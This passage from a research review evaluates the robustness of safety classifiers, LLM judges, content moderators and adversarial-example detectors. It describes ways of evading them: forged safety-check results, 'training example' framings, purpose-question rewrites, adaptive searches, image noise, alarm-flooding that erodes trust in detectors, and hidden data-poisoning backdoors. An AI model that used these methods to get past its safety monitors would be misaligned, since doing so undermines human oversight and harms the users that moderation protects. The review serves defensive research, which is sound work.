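These studies tested different classifiers with different attacks, so it is hard to say which type of classifier is more robust. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with the same attacks. Five were general-purpose language models acting as judges: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and three versions of GLM, a family of open models. Two were purpose-built classifiers from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The last was Jev, a commercial decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, one for each possible answer to questions the developer has set in advance.

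Most of the attacks were fixed templates. An attack counted as a success only if the system flagged the clean input and passed the attacked version. Because some judges give different answers to the same input, Li and colleagues also repeated each clean input. The general-purpose judges changed their decision on 4% to 9% of repeats, so a 5% success rate against one of them could come from this inconsistency. Jev changed its decision on at most 1%.

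On ordinary moderation requests, telling the judge to ignore its instructions or claiming a legitimate purpose succeeded at most 6% of the time against Jev or any general-purpose judge. A sentence that asked only why someone might want the harmful thing got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 9% past Jev.

Those passes may not have been mistakes. An explanation of why people commit a crime is much less harmful than instructions for committing it, so the attack may have removed the harm along with the high score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but did not check how an assistant would have answered. Jev's apparent advantage also came with more false alarms. Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general-purpose judges.

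The order changed on phishing emails. Some attacks added a forged result from an earlier safety check, a tactic that had never worked against Jev on moderation requests. The table shows the strongest combination of these forgeries. The last column is an estimate that assumes the attack had no effect on emails the judge had already missed.

| Judge | Phishing flagged before the attack | Attack success rate | Phishing still flagged |
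|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 62% | 29% | about 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 33% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | 28% | about 44% |
| Three GLM judges | 77% to 81% | 8% to 11% | about 69% to 75% |

The attack success rate understates the difference between the GLM judges and the others because it excludes phishing that a judge misses even without an attack.

The highest success rate in the study was against Llama Guard, a purpose-built classifier. Adding a statement that the email was a training example made Llama Guard miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. The same statement had no effect on Jev, and made Prompt Guard flag more inputs on a different task, detecting planted instructions. Llama Guard had flagged only 52% of the phishing emails without the statement, so the task suited it poorly. Still, the result shows that specialised training doesn't guarantee robustness,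 and that a test on one task can't replace a test on another.

Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search on 50 moderation requests. It succeeded on 5 against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. On 50 phishing emails, it succeeded on 6 or 7 against Jev and 13 to 20 against GPT-6 Astra. Nasr and colleagues reached far higher rates, but they used different tasks and search methods, and a failed search doesn't show that no attack exists. Jev's speed helps an attacker, since the search ran about eight times faster against it.

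### Why a filter can stop most known attacks and still fail

Adaptive attackers succeeded in most of their attempts against each filter that Nasr and colleagues tested with Gemini. Several of the other results seem to favour classifiers, but they come from fixed templates or simple attacks. Fixed jailbreak templates changed the decision of Leong's main classifier only 1% of the time, PIGuard stopped the standard template completely, and the simplest attacks on moderation requests rarely got past Jev or the general-purpose judges.

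A filter can do well in tests on known attacks and still do badly in adaptive tests. A test on known attacks measures the share of a fixed collection that the filter catches, while an adaptive test measures how often an attacker who keeps trying eventually finds a text that gets past the filter.

If a filter independently blocks each attempt with 95% probability, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. More attempts won't help if the goal is out of reach, but feedback from a near miss can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Similarly, only a small share of submissions in the human competition succeeded, but at least one did in every scenario.

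Which figure matters more depends on the attackers and on how much harm one success could do. If most attackers paste jailbreaks they found online, a filter that recognises those jailbreaks removes most of the harmful traffic. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters for this reason, even though they broke all four. If a single success would be disastrous, the adaptive figure is the better guide. Filters can also miss known attacks, as PromptGuard and Model Armor did when they let through nearly all successful uses of the standard template.

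Combining defences can make attacks harder. When the assistant was the specially trained MetaSecAlign model, adding PIGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries for a successful attack from 37 to 93. But a combination gives less protection if an attacker can attack its parts separately, and *STACK* (2025) describes an attack that defeats layered safeguards in stages.

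## How do content-moderation systems hold up?

A test of content moderation has to check both the moderator's decision and whether a person can still read the altered post and recognise the harm in it, because a hateful or fraudulent post succeeds only if people understand it. When the attack is an instruction planted for an AI assistant, success means that the assistant follows it, which a program can often check.

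Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, assume that an evasive post keeps the original's meaning, arguing that changing it would defeat the attacker's purpose. This is reasonable for a human attacker, who would notice if a threat no longer read as one. An automated search has no such check unless the tester adds one, so it may garble the post or remove the harm.

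### Two versions of one moderation model

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores content for hate and other harms. HateBench (Shen and colleagues, 2025) attacked an older model behind that service. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attacks on that model's 2024 successor.

Becker and colleagues used the original study's 120 hateful posts, all written by language models. Each attack repeatedly changed a post and queried the moderator until the hate score fell below 0.37 or it had no changes left to try. Paraphrasing needed an average of 13 queries per post, while the slowest method needed about 500. The researchers then read ten of the successful posts from each attack to check whether they were still hateful towards the same group.

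| Kind of change | Success, older model | Success, newer model | Equally hateful, newer model | Success with meaning kept, newer model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 72.8% | 71.1% | 8 of 10 | 57% |
| Character and word edits | 83.3% | 77.2% | 8 of 10 | 62% |
| Word replacement, first method | 90.3% | 86.0% | 8 of 10 | 69% |
| Word replacement, second method | 97.4% | 99.1% | 7 of 10 | 69% |
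| Second method, sparing words for the targeted group | 95.5% | 82.5% | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 93.9% | 92.0% | 7 of 10 | 64% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The second word-replacement method gets past the moderator most often, and leaving the group's name unchanged makes it less effective. But when the post must also keep its meaning, the version that leaves the name unchanged does better. Each row has only ten checked posts, so that order could be due to chance.

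Automatic measures of text quality did little to settle the matter. Combined character and word edits scored best on similarity of meaning, although they can introduce typos, and paraphrases scored best on fluency.

The newer model is slightly more robust. Becker and colleagues put the difference in attack success at about 5 percentage points, an average that treats rises and falls alike. Success rose for one attack, and counting that as a rise gives an average fall of about 4 points. Half of the total fall comes from the attack that leaves the group's name intact, which Becker and colleagues consider the most informative. The unrestricted version often damages the words that identify the group, and a classifier may be right to allow a post that no longer attacks anyone recognisable.

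For character edits, the weakest attack, the difference between 72.8% and 71.1% is about two posts, and even this small improvement is uncertain. The older model's figures come from the original study, and the same cut-off of 0.37 may give the two models different false positive rates. The original experimenters also selected posts that the older model scored above 0.055, far below that cut-off. Six of the 120 scored below 0.37 before any attack, and others may have been only slightly above it, which would make the older model look easier to evade. On a fresh random sample of 120 posts, character edits succeeded against the newer model 66.7% of the time.

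These attackers could query the moderator as often as they liked. Becker and colleagues also tested a transfer attack, using copies of the moderator trained on its answers to several thousand posts. The copies agreed with the newer model on 92% of posts, but only 22% to 33% of the attacks developed on them also worked on that model. With direct queries, the same word-replacement method had succeeded 99% of the time.

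These transfer attacks succeeded against the newer model 32% to 40% of the time on newly generated posts. Attack success rates against the older model were 25% to 37% on the original posts, so the newer model's improvement may not extend to unfamiliar text.

### When the attacking model is the weak part

*EvoHarmBench*, by Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), makes preserving a post's meaning part of the attack, whereas the HateBench replication checked for this by hand after the attacks had finished. The test uses 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social-media and local-service platforms, all of which escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts cover advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam, and many already use tricks such as sound-alike words or coded expressions.

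Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of similar content. The attack looks for one rewriting strategy that works across a whole cluster:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A second model compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful intent still is, from 0 to 1.
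4. A third model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores better across the cluster.

The loop runs for 12 rounds. A strategy's score is the average intent score of its rewrites, with rewrites the moderator blocks counted as 0. A harmless rewrite that passes adds almost nothing because its intent score is near 0. In the final count, a rewrite succeeds only if it passes the moderator and has an intent score of at least 0.5.

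Jian and colleagues tested 13 language models as moderators. The attack succeeded 73.0% to 88.8% of the time against the seven largest, averaging 80.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were practically tied for the most robust, at 73.0%, 73.1% and 73.2%. The attack's average success rate against the six small models was 91.2%. Three of those were versions trained on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, which lowered the success rate by 3 points for one model and slightly raised it for the other two.

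Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5% against the large models, compared with 91.7% for pornography.

In all of these tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, scoring and revising. Jian and colleagues chose it partly because it is less cautious than the leading models. They then varied the attacking model while keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. The first row below is from a separate test in which they submitted the posts without rewriting them.

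| Model running the attack | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| None (posts unchanged) | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.29% |

The moderator was the same in every row. A tester who had used only GPT-5.5 to attack it would have reported that about 88% of attacks fail, and could easily have credited the moderator. In fact, GPT-5.5 refused, toned down the post or returned a warning for 79.49% of the requests. It made a usable attempt on only about a fifth of the posts, and about 60% of those attempts succeeded. (It may have refused the worst posts more often, so 60% doesn't predict how well it would do if it always cooperated.)

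Qwen3-32B did not refuse to run the attack, but its 39.9% success rate was only 2.8 points above the 37.1% of posts that passed unchanged. GPT-5.5's success rate was far below that baseline. An attacker can always submit the original post, so a rate below the baseline is a sign that the attack failed and is not evidence that the moderator is robust.

The 73.0% also includes some posts that would have passed without a disguise. Gemini had blocked 62.9% of the undisguised posts, so those that would have passed anyway account for at most 37.1 points. At least 35.9 points must therefore come from posts it had blocked, which means the attack got at least 57% of the blocked posts through.

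Many rewrites made for one moderator also worked on others. Jian and colleagues took rewrites aimed at one of the three most robust models and submitted them to the other two, where 48.7% to 55.4% succeeded. An attacker without access to a platform's moderator could therefore develop rewrites against a different one.

The success rates depend on how accurately a model scores whether each rewrite is still harmful. Human reviewers read 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They found harm in 228 of the 272 that the model had scored as still harmful (83.8%), and in 128 of the 166 that it had scored as no longer harmful. Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are lower bounds, which is likely but not certain. If 83.8% of the successes against Gemini are genuine, the success rate falls from 73.0% to about 61%. Missed successes make up the difference only if at least 15% of all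 the rewrites passed Gemini with a low intent score.

The test helps the attacker by explaining each decision, which few platforms do. It includes no harmless posts, so it can't show how many false alarms each moderator would raise. The instructions for advertising posts were to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient. Stricter instructions might have stopped more attacks but also blocked more ordinary users. The instructions were the same in both tests, so leniency alone can't explain the gap between 37.1% and 73.0%.

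### Simple changes to images

Image moderation can fail without any search. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) applied seven simple changes to images and sent about 600,000 queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. Three changes altered the colours in a fixed way, and four added blur or noise at adjustable strength. None used information about the services, so these are standard attacks.

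An attack succeeded if the service flagged the original image and passed the changed one. The success rate is therefore a share of all the images the service flagged, including any harmless ones it flagged by mistake. Getting the service to pass one of those harmless images would also count as a success.

Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's services each flagged between 91% and 98.5% of the same 1,000 pornographic images before any changes. The most effective colour change got 44% of the flagged images past Amazon's service, 8% past OpenAI's and 6% past Google's. For blur and noise, Alecci and colleagues set a minimum structural similarity between the changed image and the original, where 1 means identical. At a minimum of 0.6, one kind of noise succeeded 46% of the time against Amazon's service, 32% against Google's and 30% against OpenAI's.

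These figures don't rank the services fairly. Alecci and colleagues counted any label from Amazon as a flag, but counted a label from Google only if it rated harm as likely or very likely. They also didn't test the harmless images needed to compare the services at the same false positive rate.

OpenAI's service, the same one that Becker and colleagues tested on text, also judged two other collections.

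| Images | Flagged before the change | Success of the three colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 912 of 1,000 | 1.3% to 8.1% |
| Sexual, violent and self-harm images | 704 of 3,010 | 16.3% to 34.7% |
| Hateful memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 13.6% to 21.5% |

In the mixed collection, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service, followed by sexual images. Violent images were the hardest at most similarity limits. A platform that tested the service only on pornography, where it did best, would underestimate the risk to people vulnerable to self-harm.

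According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text inputs, but Alecci and colleagues submitted each meme as an image. The service must have flagged those 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it recognises hateful memes.

Alecci and colleagues also looked for the weakest change that would get each pornographic image past OpenAI's service. For the two kinds of noise, the median level needed was about 40% of the strongest they tried. Nearly every image got through at some level of noise, and the two kinds of blur worked on 86% and 89% of images. But this part of the study didn't require the altered images to stay similar to the originals, and a very noisy image may no longer show anything harmful.

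The similarity limit is an imperfect substitute for a human viewer because it compares the structure of two images, while the harm depends on what a person can recognise. Alecci and colleagues did not ask people to judge the changed images, so their evidence that the images kept their meaning is weaker than the evidence in either text study.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

All three evaluations test a moderator alone, without a separate detector. An attack or fixed change succeeds when it moves the moderator's own score or decision into the accepted range. The intent score in EvoHarmBench and the similarity limit in the image study are there to preserve meaning, and no platform uses either to block posts. The results therefore show that a lone moderator is easy to evade, but not whether an attacker could evade it while keeping a second statistic normal.

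In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tests classifiers guarded by a separate detector, but he tries to trigger the detector rather than evade it. In his scenario, a website's classifier checks each post, and an *attack detector* looks for signs that someone has altered the post to fool the classifier. If the detector raises an alarm, a human moderator reviews the post.

RedHerring is designed to push the detector's statistic over the threshold while the classifier stays correct. A spammer might send many harmless messages that trigger the detector. The moderators check each one, find that the classifier correctly labeled it as harmless, and gradually stop trusting the detector. If the company then switches it off, the spammer can go back to ordinary evasion.

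The attack finds the words that most influence the classifier and uses a language model to suggest natural-sounding text to add beside them. It gives priority to additions that trigger the detector without changing the classifier's answer. It needs both systems' scores but not access to their internals.

Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and film reviews, with three or four classifiers for each. WDR removes words one at a time and measures how the classifier's scores change. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the input if the classifier's confidence falls sharply. UAPAD adds a fixed perturbation to the input and checks whether the classifier's output changes.

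| Detector | Average fall in detector accuracy | News articles flagged before | News articles flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 38.7 points | 13% | 39% |
| FGWS | 62.3 points | 17% | 65% |
| UAPAD | 39.0 points | 13% | 58% |

The paper's introduction and conclusion give slightly different averages, but the averages given here match its detailed results. The classifiers' own accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack rejects additions that would cause a mistake and keeps some that happen to help.

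Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the altered texts never fooled the classifier. One can object that the alarms were correct, since the detectors are meant to recognise text that an attacker has altered. The distinction makes little difference to the moderator, who still has to spend time on a review that leads to nothing.

Rusert showed three annotators 120 texts, each with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, and asked whether someone had modified the text to trick the classifier. Their majority vote agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 41% of RedHerring texts. This shows that people disbelieve the detector's alarms on RedHerring texts, but finding out whether they would come to distrust the detector in general would require watching moderators work with it over time.

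None of the texts came from real moderation, and some of the detectors did poorly on short film reviews even without an attack. With one classifier, WDR flagged 45% of the unaltered reviews, so moderators would have had good reason to ignore it.

Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts raised the detector's accuracy against a new round of the attack by only 5 to 9 points, to no more than 16.4%. Rusert found that ignoring the alarm whenever the classifier was very confident was simpler and worked better, reasoning that ordinary attacks leave a classifier unsure while RedHerring doesn't. With the confidence limit at about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on altered news articles rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

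The remedy missed these attacks because they made the classifier confident in the wrong answer, and high confidence suppressed the alarm. An attacker who knew the rule could exploit this weakness by deliberately aiming for high confidence, as some attackers of image classifiers already do, and could then ignore the detector's statistic. Rusert did not test such an attack.

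## When can an attacker not preserve the statistic?

Most of the attacks described so far succeeded because they could make progress while keeping the statistic normal. Some statistics are harder to keep normal because they are more closely tied to the attacker's goal. For small changes to an input, a simple formula gives the amount of progress an attacker loses by keeping the statistic normal.

### The cost of holding the statistic fixed

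The attacker's objective J has gradient g, the statistic T has gradient t, and the angle between g and t is θ. A small move v raises J by about g · v and T by about t · v. The attacker wants to raise J by some amount D with the shortest possible move.

With no detector, the best direction is along g. Each unit of length raises J by ‖g‖, so the attacker needs a move of length D/‖g‖.

If T has to stay fixed, the attacker can follow only the component of g perpendicular to t, as in the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues. This component has length ‖g‖ sin θ, so following it raises J by that much per unit of distance. The attacker must therefore move a distance of D/(‖g‖ sin θ), which is 1/sin θ times the distance needed without a detector. In the two-variable example, sin θ is 0.6, so leaving b unchanged lengthened the move from 1.2 to 2.

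| Angle between the gradients | Required change, compared with no detector |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 times |
| 60° | 1.15 times |
| 30° | 2.00 times |
| 10° | 5.76 times |
| 1° | 57.3 times |
| 0° | no such move |

At 90°, the statistic is unrelated to the attack, so preserving it requires no extra change. As the angle shrinks, the required change grows slowly at first. At 30° it is still only twice what it was at 90°, so a statistic has to be closely aligned with the attack to hinder it much. At 0°, any move that leaves T unchanged also leaves J unchanged, so the attacker can't make progress while preserving the statistic.

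Unrelated statistics are also common. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are usually within two degrees of a right angle. Holding 100 statistics with random gradients fixed at once would lengthen the attacker's move by less than 2%. Real gradients aren't random, but the calculation shows that adding statistics does little unless they are aligned with the attack.

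The formula gives the cost of holding T exactly still, and most detectors only require T to stay below a threshold. If θ is more than 90°, the ordinary attack lowers T, and a detector that looks only for high values won't react. If θ is 0° but T can still rise by r before reaching the threshold, the attacker can raise J by r‖g‖/‖t‖ before running out of room. (These lengths are straight-line distances. A limit on the largest change to any one pixel gives different numbers.)

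### What curvature changes

Gradients describe J and T only near one point, so an attack that looks impossible at the start may become possible further away. Suppose J = b + a² and T = b, with both variables starting at zero. Both gradients point along b, so θ is 0° and the formula rules out any progress. But raising a increases J by a² and leaves T at zero. The attacker must move a distance of 0.1 to raise J by 0.01 this way, which is ten times as far as without a detector. Raising J by 0.25 takes a move of 0.5, only twice as far as without a detector.

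Curvature can also make it harder for the attacker to preserve T. Suppose J = a and T = b + a², and the attacker starts at a = 0, where the gradients are at right angles. Raising a by 1 also raises T by 1 unless the attacker lowers b by 1, which makes the whole move 41% longer. If the attacker raises a by only 0.1, the move is just 0.5% longer.

To show that a detector is safe, a defender therefore has to prove it for every input the attacker can reach. Measuring θ only at the original image isn't enough.

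### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a result of this kind for classifiers that can reject inputs. Such a classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε.

From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

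1. If the original system accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for a version that it accepts, and return that version's label.

The new classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε/2, and the original system rejects the result. The search always finds an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of the attacked image. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the attacked image, and so within ε of x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the search returns the correct label.

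The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, although the detector may reject more normal images.

Nobody could use the constructed classifier in practice, because step 2 requires an exhaustive search through the inputs around an image, and no known method can do this reliably for a large neural network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit the robustness of today's classifiers, though he acknowledges that nobody has proved this. If he is right, a claim about a detector at distance ε should be as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

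This construction gives a quick way to check published claims. One detector's evaluation on CIFAR-10 used adaptive attacks of straight-line length up to 4. The classifier mislabelled 5% of normal images, and the detector flagged up to 20% of normal images and missed up to 19% of attacks. Even if no image were affected by more than one of these errors, the system would be robust on at least 56% of images. The construction would then give a classifier that is robust on 56% of images at length 2, compared with 10% for the best classifier known. Either the detector implied a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

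The same detector's test on handwritten digits allowed changes of length 8.9. That is more than the average distance from one digit's image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One of the two that passed was the noise-based detector that Hosseini and colleagues, and separately Tramèr and colleagues, had already broken. It passed because its designers' claims implied only 66% robustness at half the distance, where the best classifier reached 79%. Passing the check is therefore no evidence of robustness, although failing it is a reason to doubt a claim.

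Adding a detector can still help, but it only roughly doubles the size of the changes the defense can withstand. Certified results fit this pattern. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for pixel changes up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% for changes up to 8/255.

### A guarantee based on the margin

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin as the statistic and treats small margins as suspicious. To change a label, an attacker must push the original class's margin to zero, then build a margin for the new class with whatever is left of the allowed change.

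To make this exact, let L be the classifier's *Lipschitz constant*, the most that its list of scores can move for each unit of change in the input. A change of length ε moves the scores by at most Lε. The gap between two scores changes most when one rises and the other falls by the same amount, and it then changes by √2Lε. An attack that flips the label has to use up the original margin q(x) and create the new margin q(x′), so

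q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2Lε

Since q(x) can't be negative, the attacked image's margin is at most √2Lε. A detector that flags every input with a margin at or below this value catches every successful attack within ε, including those designed with full knowledge of the detector.

For example, if L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71. An attacker can turn an image with a margin of 0.4 into a misclassified image with a margin of at most 0.31, which the detector flags. The attacker can't flip an image with a margin of 0.8 within a distance of ε. But the detector also flags the unaltered image with a margin of 0.4, because the margin doesn't distinguish a normal image near the boundary from an attacked one.

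The guarantee therefore comes with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network built so that L is known to be 1. They also built two practical versions for ordinary networks, because the values of L that can be proved for those networks are too large to be useful. These versions estimate L near each input by altering the input slightly and measuring how much the margin changes. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the more elaborate practical version.

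| Distance covered | False positives, SortNet with known L | False positives, ordinary network with estimated L | Attacks covered by the guarantee, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 93.6% | 78.8% |

These distances are small. Changing every colour value by a little over two of its 255 steps gives a distance of 0.5. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a distance of up to 1.74, but at a distance of 1.0 the fully guaranteed detector flags 95% of normal images.

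The practical versions caught every attack on the ordinary network in the standard tests, but the guarantee covers only the share in the last column. It applies when the estimate of L is high enough for the particular pair of original and attacked images. An operator never sees the original, so they can't check whether the guarantee covers a given input.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack that looked for wrong labels with the largest possible margins. No attack both fooled the classifier and passed the detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. This is the right way to attack the margin, but the practical detectors also depend on the estimate of L, which the attack didn't try to manipulate. The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive at a distance of 0.5, where the detectors flag more than 90% of normal images too.

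The paper compares its new rule with the older way to use SortNet as a detector, which is to flag an input if its certified radius (the distance within which no change can flip its label) is less than ε. That radius is q/(√2L), so the two rules are algebraically the same. Yet at a distance of 0.3, the paper reports a false positive rate of 59% for the older rule and 31.5% for the new one. The difference may come from the constants used rather than from a better detector.

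Larger margins would reduce the false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ordinary network on attack images, its false positive rate at a distance of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%. This fits Tramèr's result, since a more robust classifier improved detection.

### Looking stable while being wrong

The margin is useful only while the attacker's allowed change is small. When the allowed change is larger, a standard attack can produce a wrong label with a huge margin. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured this on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Confidence separated normal from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37 when each pixel could change by 2/255. At 8/255 the AUROC fell to 0.02, which means the classifiers were nearly always more confident on the attacked images than on the normal ones.

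Kalita and Singh compared confidence with a consistency score. They altered each image in six mild ways, including a 2° rotation, a slight blur and a little noise. The score is high if the label stays the same and the confidence hardly changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 at 2/255, where they had predicted that consistency would do better than confidence.

There is reason to expect this score to be hard to preserve. Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration that moves the classifier's scores by some distance can flip the label only if the margin is at most √2 times that distance. An attacker can therefore ensure that a wrong label survives all six alterations by giving it a large enough margin, but this takes a larger change than just crossing the boundary.

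They then tested an adaptive attack on four of the classifiers. It maximised the classifier's error minus λ times a penalty for unstable answers.

| Pixel limit | λ | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

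With λ = 5, the attacked images looked more stable than normal ones, but very few fooled the classifier. To evade the score completely with this attack, the attacker had to give up most successes against the classifier.

The true trade-off is probably less severe. An AUROC of 0.09 is far below 0.5, so the attack pushed the score further than necessary. The images also start out stable and correctly labelled, so an attack with a heavy penalty can do well on its objective without changing the label. Weights between 1 and 5 might have given a better balance, and an attack that optimizes one goal at a time, like that of Bryniarski and colleagues, might have too.

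The table also doesn't report how many attacks both succeeded and evaded detection. When only 6% of attacks succeed, the AUROC mostly reflects the 94% that failed, so it is weak evidence of whether the successful ones evaded detection. Kalita and Singh tested only this objective and do not claim robustness.

### Hiding poisoned training data

Attackers who poison training data instead of altering the inputs to a finished model face a similar trade-off. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who plant examples in a dataset of image-text pairs so that a model trained on it learns a false association. Each planted pair may look ordinary, but together the pairs must influence the model strongly enough to teach it the association.

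TraceGuard tries to measure signs of this shared influence. Its six statistics include how often a phrase recurs across the collection and whether examples with similar images also have similar texts. It aims to use statistics that an attacker can't make normal without weakening the attack, which in the earlier geometry means a small θ. Across 19 attacks not adapted to it, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones.

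Li, Xiao and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of the filter and let them alter the images, the wording or both. The results differed between attacks:

- BadCLIP++ became much weaker when it evaded the filter. With both images and wording adapted, the filter found only 1% of the poisoned examples, but the attack's success rate with no filter fell from 87.40% to 8.07%.
- Rewording alone didn't hide either BadCLIP++ or an attack called MP-Nav. The filter still found all their poisoned examples.
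- Text-Guided Backdoor kept much of its effect. With two alternative phrasings, the share of poisoned examples found fell from 100% to 12.67%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

In the first result, the filter missed an attack that hardly worked. A tester who looked only at detection would have counted this as a severe failure of the filter. The third result is a real failure, because the adapted attack kept roughly half its original success despite the filter. Without adaptation or a filter, Text-Guided Backdoor succeeded about 34% of the time, though this varied widely between training runs.

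A likely reason is that the frequency of repeated phrases had been the clearest sign of Text-Guided Backdoor, perfectly separating its poisoned examples in an earlier test. Splitting one phrase into several with the same meaning lowers each phrase's frequency, but the model can still learn from the shared meaning. The statistic therefore depended more on the attack's wording than the attack's effect did.

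### Why the guarantees don't cover rewritten text

The guarantees for images rely on a measure of how much an image has changed, and no comparable measure works for text. A slightly changed image usually still shows the same thing, so a proof that covers every image within a distance ε of the original covers many of the attacks that matter.

One candidate is the number of words that a writer inserts, deletes or replaces. Compare these three questions:

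- How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?
- How do I paint the frame on my neighbour's door?
- What is a way to open next door's lock without its key?

Replacing two words in the first question produces the second, which is harmless. The third is a request for the same thing as the first but shares few words with it. A guarantee wide enough to cover the third question would also cover the second, so a classifier that satisfied it would have to flag both. The test on handwritten digits with changes of length 8.9 had the same flaw.

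Tramèr's proof does apply to counts of edited words, since they obey the *triangle inequality*: if one text is two edits from a second, and the second is three edits from a third, the first is at most five edits from the third. But the proof then covers only small numbers of edits, while an attacker can rewrite the whole text. The attacker has to preserve the meaning, and sameness of meaning doesn't behave like a distance. Each rewrite in a series can seem to preserve the meaning, yet the last text can mean something quite different from the first. Tramèr gives the example of attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. The proof doesn't apply to them because the usual measure of a patch's size breaks the triangle inequality.

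The margin detector has a related problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method needs only a score margin and a limit on the numerical size of the change, so it isn't restricted to images. A safety classifier has a margin, and a defender could limit how far the numbers that represent words inside a language model can move. But replacing a word changes those numbers in a discrete step. If the guarantee covers a distance of 0.5 and the smallest possible replacement moves the numbers by 1.2, the guarantee covers no rewrites. Raising the limit to include ordinary paraphrases would also raise the threshold, and the detector would then flag most harmless text.

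A defender could instead check every text on a fixed list of permitted rewrites. Even a ten-word text with five substitutes for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, and the guarantee would not cover unlisted substitutes or sentences with a different structure.

The 1/sin θ formula doesn't apply to text either, because it describes very small steps and text has none, but its two extremes have counterparts. At one extreme, perplexity has little to do with whether a request is harmful, so an attacker can preserve it by writing fluently, without giving up any of the goal. At the other, a classifier would flag every wording that still does the harm. An attacker couldn't evade such a classifier without giving up the goal, but nobody can list all those wordings, so testers have to attack the classifier to look for ones it misses.

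## Can a detector be hardened against an attacker who knows its statistic?

When testers find inputs that a detector misses, its designers can train it on those inputs. They can also check inputs in batches, because attacks that look normal one at a time may look odd together. Both remedies usually stop the attacks that prompted them. Testers have to attack the repaired detector to find out whether it also stops an attacker who knows about the repair.

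### Retraining as a game

Designers can apply adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* describes this as a *minimax* game:

min over φ of the average of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(x + δ)) }

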